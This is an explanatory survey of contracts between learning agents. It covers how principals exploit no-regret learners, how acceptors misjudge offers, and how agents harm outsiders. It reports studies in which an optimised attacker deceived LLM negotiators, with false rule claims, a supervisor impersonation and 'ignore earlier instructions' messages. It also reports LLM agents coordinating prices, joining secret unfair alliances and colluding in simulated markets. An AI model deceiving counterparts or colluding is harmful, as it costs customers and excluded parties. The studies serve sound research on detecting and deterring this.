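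*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* also proves that if the learner has only two actions, low external regret is enough to stop the principal from gaining by changing its offer over time. If the example had no option of moderate work, the principal would have to pay at least 58.3% of output on average to keep the learner working hard. Paying more at first and nothing later would earn the principal 1.25 per round, the same as offering 58.3% throughout. The principal's gain in the original example depends on the learner switching from hard work to moderate work instead of stopping.

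Low swap regret limits the principal to what it could earn with a fixed contract, but does not guarantee the learner a fair share. In the example, the best fixed contract also leaves the learner with 0.

### When a learner gains by being exploitable

In the 300-round example, the learner is no worse off than under the best fixed contract, and welfare rises from 1 to about 1.17 per round because the learner works harder. In other cases the learner loses. Guruganesh and colleagues give an example with two fixed contracts that are equally profitable for the principal, one of which would pay the learner 1/6 per round. A free-fall contract leaves the learner with nothing and raises the principal's profit from 1/3 to 5/12.

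More surprisingly, the learner can earn more because the principal expects to exploit it. Consider a constructed example with four actions:

| Action | Cost | Output | Smallest share for which the learner chooses it | Principal's earnings at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Light work | 0.3 | 1.5 | 20% | 1.2 |
| Moderate work | 3.1 | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| Hard work | 22.3 | 25 | 96% | 1 |

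The best fixed contract pays 20% and leaves the learner with 0. Against a mean-based learner, the principal can instead profit by paying 96% for five sixths of the rounds and then nothing. The learner earns 1.7 per round while it is being paid and loses 3.1 per round afterwards, so it averages 0.9 per round overall. The principal averages about 1.67.

A learner that stopped working when the pay stopped would do even better given the same offers, averaging about 1.42. But a principal that knew this would instead pay 20% throughout, and the learner would gain nothing. The mean-based learner benefits because its slow response acts as a commitment to work later in return for high pay now.

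Guruganesh and colleagues prove that this effect can be large. They construct games with n actions in which the best free-fall contract multiplies welfare by a factor proportional to n and the learner's payoff by a factor proportional to log n. The result holds under small changes to the rewards, but the principal must know how the learner behaves and choose its offers accordingly. In auctions, by contrast, a seller can use the same kind of commitment to take the entire surplus, leaving a mean-based buyer with nothing.

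### Why the principal needs to know when the game ends

A free-fall contract earns the principal more than the best fixed contract only if the principal times it well. In the 300-round example, the principal has earned 150 when it stops paying the learner after round 200, compared with 200 from the best fixed contract. The free-fall contract catches up at round 250. After round 300, the learner stops working, and if the principal still pays nothing, the fixed contract catches up at round 350. The free-fall contract therefore does better only if the game ends between rounds 250 and 350.

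The principal could protect its lead by offering slightly more than 50% from round 300 on. The learner would then do moderate work, and the principal would stay about 50 ahead of what it would have earned with the fixed contract. As the game went on, though, this lead would become a smaller fraction of the principal's total earnings.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that this limit is general. Suppose the principal knows only that the game will last between T and γT rounds, and wants to beat the best fixed contract by a given percentage no matter when the game ends. This is impossible if γ is large enough, even if the principal randomises its offers. But for any given γ, the principal can still guarantee some advantage if a free-fall contract would have helped it with a known end date. An uncertain end date therefore reduces the exploitation but does not eliminate it, and it does not protect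 the learner if the principal decides when the game ends.

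## Agents that accept bad terms

The worker loses because it adjusts too slowly and keeps working for many rounds after the pay stops. An agent can also lose in a single decision, by signing a contract that leaves it worse off than refusing would. The agent has to estimate what the contract is worth, and a proposer can profit from its mistakes.

### How a trained agent decides whether to sign

A learned acceptor signs when

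estimated reward under the contract > estimated fallback value

Accepting a contract is a harmful mistake if the agent's fallback is actually worth more. The agent may have overrated the contract, underrated the fallback, or both.

In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, these estimates come from the two-phase training method described earlier, which the paper calls MOCA (multi-objective contract augmentation learning). In the first phase, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how much reward to expect from each. If the contract space includes a contract with zero transfers, which is the same as no contract, they also learn how much to expect without one. In the second phase, the agents stop changing how they play. This makes it easier for the acceptor to learn to vote, because the reward that follows a given contract no longer shifts.

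An agent's estimates depend on the partners it trained with. Suppose B, in the earlier river example, gets 2 without a contract and gains another 7 from a clean river. Under a contract, B pays A 4 for a day's work. B's training partners always removed all the waste in a day but never cleaned without pay, so B expects 2 + 7 − 4 = 5 from signing and 2 from refusing. The table shows what happens when B keeps these estimates with other partners.

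| New partner | B's true reward if it signs | B's true reward if it refuses | Gain B expects | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves like the training partners | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Removes only half the waste in a day | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Would remove half the waste without pay | 5 | 5.5 | 3 | −0.5 |

B signs in all three cases. It overestimates the contract's value when its partner is slow, and underestimates how well it would do without the contract when its partner would clean anyway. Neither partner deceives it. The MOCA experiments trained all the agents together and did not test them with unfamiliar partners, so the results do not show how common such errors are.

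An acceptor trained with a single proposer can also learn to accept almost any contract. In an experiment from *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), a professor who writes recommendation letters learned what price to charge, while the recipient learned whether to accept. Over 4,000 episodes, the recipient learned to accept nearly every contract and accepted costlier ones more often than cheaper ones. The paper suggests that a high price may shift risk to the professor.

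Accepting almost every contract may be reasonable, because the proposer was also learning to offer contracts that the recipient would accept. But an agent that rarely refuses gets little new evidence about how it would do without a contract. If its prospects without one improve, it may keep accepting contracts that are no longer worthwhile.

### Why a searching proposer finds the errors

Even an acceptor whose estimates are right on average is vulnerable to a proposer that can try many offers. In a hypothetical example, a proposer has 100 different offers, each of which would leave the acceptor 1 unit below its fallback value. The acceptor knows its fallback value, but its estimate of each offer has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5.

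An offer looks acceptable only if the error is above 1, or two standard deviations, which happens about 2.3% of the time. The chance that the acceptor takes at least one of the 100 offers is

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

| Standard deviation of the error | 1 offer | 10 offers | 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| 1 | 16% | 82% | almost 100% |

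The bad offers that the acceptor takes look to it about 0.19 better than the fallback on average, although each is actually 1 worse. Its errors average zero over all the offers, but not over the ones it accepts.

The proposer can benefit from an acceptor's mistake without recognizing it as one. Transfers sum to zero, so any excess the acceptor transfers goes to the other signatories. A proposer that learns from reward will repeat the offers that earned it the most, including those the acceptor misjudged.

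The calculation assumes independent errors, but a neural network probably makes similar errors about similar contracts, so 100 variations on one fine may amount to only a few independent attempts. However, if the acceptor misjudges a whole range of similar contracts, the proposer can keep making the terms worse until the acceptor starts to refuse.

The proposer also has to be able to withstand the failed attempts. This is easy if a refusal does the proposer little harm, if many acceptors share the same policy, or if the proposer can practise on a copy. The last two conditions often hold when the acceptors are language models, because many customers use the same model and anyone with access to it can practise on it.

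### An opponent trained for profit

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, March 2026) reported a search of this kind against language model agents. The search changed only the attacker's prompt. The attacker's model, GPT-5.2, and the target's prompt and model stayed fixed. In each of five rounds, an algorithm wrote three variants of every prompt in its pool, had the attacker play with them, and kept the four that earned the most. The algorithm received only the attacker's profit, without examples of attacks or any judgement of the messages.

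The attacker and the target could exchange messages and make moves over at most ten turns in each of four games:

- **Bargaining.** They divide 100 points, and each has a cost of 30 if they agree. An agreement therefore leaves 40 to share. Without one, both get 0.
- **Trade.** The seller has a cost of 40 and the buyer values the product at 80, which again leaves 40 to share.
- **A joint project.** The project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player. Each privately commits an amount and gets it back if the total falls short.
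- **An auction.** Each bidder values the item at 30, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid.

Bargaining and trade most resemble accepting a contract, because the target can guarantee itself 0 by refusing. The table shows bargaining results averaged over 20 episodes. The last column shows the effect of a defence described below.

| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target after search | Target with added rules |
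|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the attacker took about half of the 40 points. Afterwards, every target lost points on average. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 of the 100 points, although it had to give up 30 points to agree.

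GPT-5.2 lost more than Kimi-K2, although the attacker's lower profits against it make it look less exploitable. The two players' results add up to 40 after a deal and 0 otherwise. For GPT-5.2, the average results add up to 26, which implies that it agreed in about 65% of episodes and lost about 20 per deal. For each of the other five models, the averages add up to 40, so those models apparently always agreed to a deal.

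The attacker's profit also rose against every target in the other games. In trade, it ranged from 36.8 to 60.3 and exceeded the available 40 against five of the six models. In the joint project, GPT-OSS-120B paid the entire cost of 100 for something worth 70 to it. It also let the attacker win the auction with an average profit of 29.2, which means the winning bid was less than 1 on average.

### How the attacker changed the target's mind

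The attacker made false claims about the rules in many of its messages. In bargaining, it said a display fault had swapped the two shares, so an offer of 5 really gave the target 95. In the auction, it posed as a supervisor and said the only valid bids were 0 to 3. In the joint project, it said the system might record only the first commitment, so the target should pay nearly everything at once.

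Other messages used ordinary bargaining tactics. The attacker opened with a low price, mentioned a rival offer about to expire, or asked for the lowest price the seller would take. It also claimed it could contribute no more than 20 to the project. In one auction, it suggested that both players bid around 15, then bid 20 itself. Some messages were honest, such as a proposal to split the points equally.

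Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacker relied mainly on negotiation tactics rather than jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In several of their examples, however, the attacker tells the target to ignore its earlier instructions, which makes the distinction less clear. They sorted the attacker's messages into types but did not measure how much profit each type produced.

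Unlike in the example with 100 offers, random estimation error is an unlikely reason for accepting 5 points in the bargaining game, because working out the value of a split takes one subtraction. The attacker instead changed what the target believed about the rules or whose instructions it should follow. A proposer that can send messages can therefore create errors as well as find them. Proposers in the MOCA experiments couldn't create errors this way because they could only choose a number.

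### Rules learned from bad deals

To see whether the targets could learn from these losses, the researchers gave the target model the most damaging episodes. The model summarised its mistakes as a short list of rules, which the researchers added to the start of its prompt. The model then played the same attacker again.

In bargaining, all six targets went from an average loss to an average gain between 1.6 and 9.3. Average results also became positive in trade and the joint project, and the attacker no longer made a profit of 25 or more in any auction. The rules therefore prevented most of the harmful deals, but the targets still got less than a quarter of the 40 points in bargaining. Against the attacker's original prompt, they would have got almost half if they had always reached a deal.

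This was an easy test because the attacker did not adapt to the rules. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary results in which most of the improved targets still did well after a new search, but a minority needed more rounds of attack and defence. Newer models also make such mistakes without a trained attacker. In the catering negotiations of Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, agents accepted deals that left them worse off 15.1% of the time.

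### Contracts that language models wrote for each other

CoopEval is a gentler test, because nobody trained its agents to exploit each other and they could not send messages. Tewolde and colleagues used five models, one of them in two versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash all date from 2025, and GPT-4o from May 2024. Gemini played both with and without reasoning. Every combination of models played these four dilemmas:

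| Game | Choices | Points if all cooperate | Points if all defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0 | 2 each | 1 each |
| Public goods, 3 players | Each keeps 1 point or puts it in a pool that grows by half and is shared equally | 1.5 each | 1 each |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Each names a number from 2 to 5; if they differ, the lower player gets its number plus 2 and the other gets that number minus 2 | 5 each | 2 each |
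| Trust game | Player 1 decides whether to invest while player 2 decides whether to share the returns | 10 each | 4 each |

Each player proposed a contract that assigned a number of points to every action. If the number was positive, a player who took that action would receive that many points from the others, and if it was negative, the player would give points to them. Players could vote for as many proposals as they liked, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

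Most proposals were sensible. In the public goods game, 94% of them made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma 81% did. The trust game was harder, and only 50% to 67% of most models' proposals there made mutual cooperation stable, compared with 83% of Claude's. Outside the trust game, at least one proposal usually won every player's vote, and players signed the winning contract even more often.

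On a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation, the models averaged 0.80 with contracts, 0.70 with a mediator that could act on the players' behalf, and 0.59 with repeated play. The scores with contracts varied widely between models. The table uses the same scale.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
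| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.72 | 1.55 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | −0.31 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Contracts lowered the average score in only one of the 24 combinations of model and game, Claude in the public goods game, so a low score with contracts does not mean that a model would have done better without them. GPT-4o averaged −0.13 without contracts because it sometimes cooperated with partners that defected.

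### Favourable terms or defection

The payments depend on what a player does, not on who it is, so they cancel out when everyone cooperates. Each player then scores exactly 1, however large the payments are. A model can average more than 1 only if somebody in its games did not cooperate. It can do this mainly by defecting against a partner that cooperates or by collecting payments under the contract.

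One of the sample contracts in the paper's appendix gives 18 points to a player who chooses one action and deducts 3 from a player who chooses the other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where this contract rewarded cooperation, a lone defector would transfer 21 points to its partner and end up with −18. Rational players would both cooperate and transfer nothing. But a player that defected at random one time in ten against a cooperative partner would average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−18) = 0, which is less than the 1 it would get if both defected. Its partner would average 3.9. The contract is therefore bad for a player that makes mistakes, even though its terms are the same for both players.

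GPT-4o may be such a player. In other parts of the benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues found cases where it recognised the best action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". They also tested a simpler game in which players only had to coordinate on the better of two outcomes. Contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen, possibly because the terms were too complicated for them.

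The appendix makes it possible to trace some of the gains:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** No model averaged more than full cooperation would have given it, so there is no extra gain to explain.
- **Public goods.** Without payments, a player always gets between 0.5 and 2 points. The reported spread across the three runs implies that Claude averaged less than 0.5 in at least one run and that Qwen averaged more than 2 in at least one. Contract payments must have caused part of Claude's loss and part of Qwen's gain.
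- **Traveler's Dilemma and trust game.** A player can beat the cooperative result without any payments, by naming 4 against a partner's 5 or by keeping the returns on an investment. The averages do not show how much came from this and how much from the contract.

Claude's loss may come from a single bad run. The figures fit two runs in which it averaged about 1.5 points, the score for full cooperation, and one in which it averaged about −0.4. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Such niceness could lower its score considerably if the winning contract rewarded defection, as some of the sample contracts may. Gemini's high scores in this game may partly come from the same run.

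Identical terms can also favour one side, as the trust game shows. Suppose the contract gives 5 points to a player who invests or shares. Player 1 then does best to invest, and player 2 does best to keep the returns of 20 and pay player 1 5 points. They end up with 5 and 15. Both do better than the 4 they would each get by defecting, but player 2 takes 11 of the 12 points of surplus. The contract is one-sided even though neither player has made a mistake, and the benchmark counts player 2's profitable action as defection.

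### What selection changed

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to models that scored better. All six versions began with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, a version's share grew or shrank according to how well it scored against the current mix.

Without contracts, selection lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative GPT-4o disappeared. With contracts, selection raised it from 0.80 to almost exactly 1. Claude's score rose from 0.56 to 0.80 as the models that sometimes defected became rarer, while the score of Gemini without reasoning fell from 1.14 to 1.00. Gemini's extra gain therefore depended on partners that became rare.

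None of the models learned during the simulation, and GPT-4o's score fell further, to 0.37. Selection therefore made exploitation rarer by removing the weaker models, which did not protect anyone still using them. No new models entered the simulation. A proposer that searched for errors, as Wang and colleagues' attacker did, might have found weaknesses in the models that survived.

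## Agreements that harm outsiders

In most of the cases so far, the loser had signed the agreement or received the threat. Two agents can also sign a contract that they both understand and gain from, but that harms someone who never signed it.

### A contract that both signatories want

In this constructed example, a joint project by A and B raises each of their payoffs by 1 and lowers C's by 5. Neither would do its part without a binding contract, because each would rather leave the work to the other. A contract gives them a combined surplus of 2, so both sign, and total welfare falls by 3. The table shows how the result depends on C's rights. All amounts are changes relative to no project.

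| Rule | What happens | A | B | C | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B can sign without C | The project goes ahead | +1 | +1 | −5 | −3 |
| A and B can sign without C, but C can first make them an offer | C pays each of them 1 to refrain | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| A and B can sign without C, but A can first make an offer to both | C pays 5, of which A keeps 4 and B gets 1 | +4 | +1 | −5 | 0 |
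| Every contract needs C's signature | C refuses, and there is no project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B must compensate C | They would owe 5 to gain 2, so they do not sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Letting C bargain is enough to prevent the loss of welfare, but C may have to pay for it. If A makes the offer, C ends up as badly off as if the project had gone ahead. Whether this is extortion depends on whether A and B would have wanted the project if C had no way to pay them.

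The welfare theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues relies on every agent in the game having a veto. In the example, A and B would not carry out the project without a contract, so C can protect itself by refusing it, without losing anything.

The veto protects C much less if A and B would carry out the project even without a contract, or if they can sign a separate one after C refuses. C's fallback value is then −5, and an ideal proposer can leave C with that value. The theorem still holds in the first case, since the agents agree to drop the project and welfare is as high as possible, but it does not protect C from having to pay. The theorem also doesn't cover people who are not agents in the game, such as the customers of two firms whose pricing programs sign a contract. These people have no veto, and the theorem's measure of welfare leaves out their losses.

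### Exclusive deals and side payments

Economists call harm like C's an externality. Ilya Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) analyses a party that makes offers to several others, when what each one signs affects the rest. If the contracts hurt those who refuse to sign, the parties sign more of them than would maximise welfare.

Exclusive-dealing contracts, in which buyers promise not to buy from a seller's rival, are a standard example. Suppose each of three buyers would save 6 if a cheaper rival entered the market, and the existing seller would lose 5 in profit on each buyer. The rival can cover its costs only if at least two buyers are free to deal with it. The seller pays two of them 6 each to sign exclusive contracts, which keeps the rival out and protects a profit of 15 at a cost of 12. The two buyers who sign break even, but the third loses 6, so welfare falls by 3 even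 before counting the rival's lost profit. The third buyer cannot prevent this, because the seller does not need its signature.

The seller might be able to pay less than 12. A buyer that expects the other two to sign loses nothing by signing too, since the rival will stay out anyway, so it might accept a token payment. If all three reason this way, they all sign and each loses almost 6. Each buyer is right that it would gain nothing by refusing, but only because the other two sign.

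The outsider can also be the party that pays the agents. *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (Aguiar, Venkitasubramaniam and Gupta, 2021) analyses a principal that pays two agents for their output but cannot observe their effort. To limit its spending, the principal pays less per unit as their total output rises, so the agents can raise the rate by producing less. If one agent is more skilled, it can do all the work and pay the other to do none.

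The next table applies their formulas to a case where effort costs the skilled agent half as much as it costs the other agent. It ignores random variation in output and gives amounts in thousandths.

| | Total output | Skilled agent's gain | Other agent's gain | Principal's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents work independently | 583 | 139 | 94 | 292 |
| Skilled agent pays the other 95 not to work | 433 | 140 | 95 | 152 |

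The agents gain about 2 between them, and the principal loses 140. The deal needs an enforcer, or at least repeated interaction, because the less skilled agent could earn more by taking the payment and working anyway.

Aguiar and colleagues show that the agents can profit from collusion if they deal with the principal a fixed number of times, even if the principal knows how skilled they are. If they deal with the principal indefinitely, the principal can compare each agent's average output with what that agent would produce independently, and penalise both from then on if both averages differ from the expected values. As the number of rounds grows, the principal becomes almost certain to detect the collusion. These are theorems about rational agents, and nobody trained any agents to test them.

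### Alliances that agents learned to form

In an early example with trained agents, Hughes and colleagues (2020) studied games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so any gain to an alliance comes from the other players.

Forming an alliance can be a social dilemma. In 54% of 1,000 randomly generated games with three players and two actions each, one player could put the other two in a social dilemma by sticking to a fixed policy. In Odd One Out, for example, a player wins a reward of 1 if its action differs from the other two players', and all three share the reward if their actions match. If one player never changes its action, the others can get an average reward of 3/8 each by copying it in three quarters of rounds. But independent learners ended up never copying it, so the player with the fixed action won every time.

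The main experiments used a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or throws it away. When all the original chips are gone, whoever holds the most chips wins a reward of 1, and tied players share it. If everyone throws their chips away, each gets 1/3. Two players that give chips to each other can get 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing, but each would do better by receiving chips and giving none back. Without contracts, learners soon stopped giving chips.

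The researchers then added contracts between pairs of players. On every turn, each player could propose a contract by naming a partner, an action for the partner and one for itself. If two players' proposals matched, the contract became binding.

| Who could sign | How the environment enforced contracts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three players | It blocked every action except the promised one | The two signatories got 1/2 each and the third player got 0 |
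| All three | It blocked every action except the promised one | Players competed for partners, and rewards fluctuated during training |
| All three | It deducted 1 from a player that broke its promise | Two players got 1/2 each and the third got 0 |

When contracts carried penalties, a player had six time steps to keep its promise. Agents at first learned never to sign contracts, because their early random play broke most of them and drew penalties. The researchers solved this by making agents propose randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents first signed contracts to throw chips away, and only later found that contracts to exchange chips earned higher rewards.

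The outsider's reward fell from 1/3 to 0 without anyone deceiving it or breaking an agreement. Hughes and colleagues present this as a success, because goods begin to circulate once agents can trust each other. Total reward stays at 1, so the alliance only redistributes it. Every outcome of such a game maximises welfare, so the welfare theorem does not help the excluded player. A rule requiring all three players to sign would help, because each could refuse any contract that gave it less than 1/3.

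Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, found a similar effect in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. They let some of the agents, which were trained by reinforcement learning, sign binding contracts about the next turn. To choose a contract, two agents simulated how the game might continue and looked for a deal with a high Nash bargaining score, which counts only the two signatories' prospects.

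Agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not negotiate. Agents that could agree only not to attack each other won up to 56% more often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, so the largest figures presumably come from games with six negotiators and one player who could not negotiate. If every game has one winner, that player would then win about 6% of games when the others could agree on exact moves, compared with 14% if all seven were equal. The agents had learned only how to play. The researchers wrote the negotiation procedure and kept the trained networks fixed.

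### Collusion with and without an agreement

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as an outcome in which agents earn more, and a third party does worse, than in the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Collusion is explicit if the agents agree to it, and tacit if they learn without an agreement to act in ways that, for example, keep prices high. Only explicit collusion can involve an enforceable contract.

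Language models have proposed explicit agreements of this kind with nothing to enforce them. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a report by the company Andon Labs on Claude Opus 4.6, which was running a simulated vending machine business. The model proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would join secret alliances. In each four-player game, they offered one model a private channel or a secret strategic hint to share with one other player, and told it this would be unfair to the other two. The alliance formed only if the chosen partner also accepted. Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but often accepted the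 same tools when they were described neutrally. Under the neutral description, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time.

Zeng and Rudzicz also had four small models keep playing with the tools. Allies coordinated against the other players and created lasting score gaps. The hints included instructions to do this, such as never challenging a partner's bluff, so the results with hints partly measure how well the models followed instructions. Players formed these alliances by mutual consent, but nothing stopped them from betraying their partners.

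There is much less evidence about learned agents that use enforceable contracts against outsiders. The Gifting experiments are the clearest case, and the Diplomacy agents are a partial one. Wyse and colleagues let language models write and sign enforceable contracts, but their game has only two players, both signatories. None of these experiments tests a contract like the one in the example with C, which benefits its signatories while lowering total welfare.

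Most of the evidence on harm to outsiders concerns tacit collusion over prices. Studies often use Q-learners, reinforcement learning agents that estimate the long-run reward of each action in each situation. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) describes earlier simulations in which pairs of Q-learners set prices without communicating. The pairs typically captured about 70% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing firms, at the expense of their customers.

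### Testing whether high prices have an enforcer

Two firms can keep their prices high because each would punish the other for a price cut, or because neither has learned that a cut would be profitable. Customers pay the same either way, but the remedy may differ. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) developed a way to tell these cases apart. They copy a running simulated market, force one firm in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compare how its rival behaves in the copy and the original. Both versions use the same random numbers. If both firms charge 1.81 and one cuts its price to 1.63, a rival that enforces high prices should lower its own price in the next period by enough to make the first firm's cut unprofitable.

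They applied this test to small language models trained by reinforcement learning against different rivals. After training, each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows results for Qwen3-0.6B.

| Training rival | Price against a copy | Response to a 10% price cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Close to competitive | None | No clear gain or loss |
| A program that copied the model's last price | About twice cost | None | Yes, in all three training runs |
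| A program that often undercut the model | About twice cost | Matches the cut | No, in four of nine training runs |

In the second and third rows, the firms earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but only one of the two kinds of training produced firms that enforced high prices. This difference could not be detected from prices and profits alone. The enforcement was weak. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and two of the four successful runs met the standard only narrowly. In two of the other five runs, the copies undercut each other until the high prices collapsed.

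The models enforced high prices mainly by copying the last price they saw. The program that undercut them would have stopped if they had responded with a costly price war, but none of them learned to do this on their own. In each training run, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a price cut. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one of every ten responses during training, the model learned to wage one in all four runs, but in three of them it did so only in situations like those where Tran and Yu had forced one.

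When a rival cut its price in the pricing game, Q-learners punished it by lowering theirs 1.3 times as much, so the deviation lost money. Of nine language models that received only a prompt, GPT-5.2 alone punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and several other models mentioned them without ever retaliating. A model's statements about its strategy are therefore poor evidence of an enforced cartel. Firms in these markets could not sign contracts, so the results do not show how they would behave if contracts were available.

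### Learners that cannot collude tacitly

Nisan and Zerah prove that a broad class of learners cannot sustain high prices in a standard pricing game. They call a learner domination-avoiding if it rarely plays an action that another action would have beaten in nearly every past round. More precisely, for any fraction ε > 0, there is a fraction δ > 0 such that in a long enough game, the learner spends at most a fraction ε of rounds on actions that another action would have beaten in all but a fraction δ of the rounds so far.

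A constructed example shows why such learners compete. Two sellers each choose a high, medium or low price. The table shows one seller's profit in each case, first in the original market and then under a contract that makes a seller who charges less than the high price pay the other 4.

| Seller's price | Rival charges high | Rival charges medium | Rival charges low | The same three cases with the contract |
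|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 6 | 3 | 10, 10, 7 |
| Medium | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8, 8, 4 |
| Low | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5, 9, 5 |

Without the contract, the medium price earns more than the high one whatever the rival charges, so both sellers learn to stop charging the high price. After that, the low price earns more than the medium one in almost every round. Both sellers end up charging the low price and earning 5 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had charged the high price.

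Nisan and Zerah prove that this process removes the same actions in any finite game. In their pricing game, two such learners eventually charge close to the competitive price in almost every round. The theorem covers mean-based learners and those with low swap regret. A principal can use free-fall contracts to exploit mean-based learners, so a seller that learns this way can be easy to exploit yet unable to collude tacitly with a similar rival. Low external regret is not enough for the theorem, because they also construct a pair of learners with low external regret that reaches arbitrarily high prices.

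The theorem does not apply to Q-learners because they account for future profits. A Q-learner can learn that a price cut earns more today but leads to lower prices later, and so avoid it. A domination-avoiding learner cannot accept a loss now for a gain later, but Nisan and Zerah expect that more capable agents will often be able to.

Customers also lose the theorem's protection once the sellers can sign a binding contract. In the last column of the table, the high price beats both alternatives whatever the rival does. By the same theorem, both sellers learn to charge it, and neither ever pays the fine. A fine produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma in the same way, but here cooperation harms customers, who are not party to the contract. A regulator that required firms to use such learners would therefore also have to restrict the contracts those firms can sign.

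### Enforced rules and written prohibitions

Customers usually cannot veto a deal between sellers, so they depend on rules that someone else enforces. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested such rules in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms run by language models could each produce two goods. When firms collude in this market, they usually divide the goods between them, so that each faces little competition in its own.

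The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts included a prohibition on collusion. In the third, a program monitored public market data for signs of collusion and applied a published list of sanctions. The firms received a notice of their status every round. Sanctions began with a warning and rose to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, then temporary exclusion from the market. Firms that began to compete again could return to good standing.

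Each condition had 90 runs, spread over three models and three pairs of different models. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms' specialisation and market shares exceeded those in the competitive equilibrium.

| Condition | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion (score of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% |

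The enforced rules lowered the average score for all six models and pairs. The written prohibition had mixed effects, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it than without it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a condition. A sanction deters collusion if its cost multiplied by the probability of detection is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns a firm an extra 100 and the program detects it a quarter of the time, the sanction has to cost at least 400. But the threat of sanctions did not keep most firms from colluding at first. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, an average of almost five per run.

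The experiment may overstate the benefit to customers. The program punished firms for specialisation and concentrated market shares, which the researchers also used to measure collusion. A firm could improve its score by avoiding these patterns while still keeping prices high. Profits were 16% lower than without rules, but part of that fall came from the fines.

In Garra (2026), *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 periods under one of two prompts. Under the prompt that stressed long-run profit, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price of 1.47, though only about 5% ended above the monopoly price of 1.93. A written warning lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages that grew with the amount the firms overcharged brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that took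 no part in the collusion and set random prices lowered prices the most, to below the competitive benchmark for a market with such a seller.

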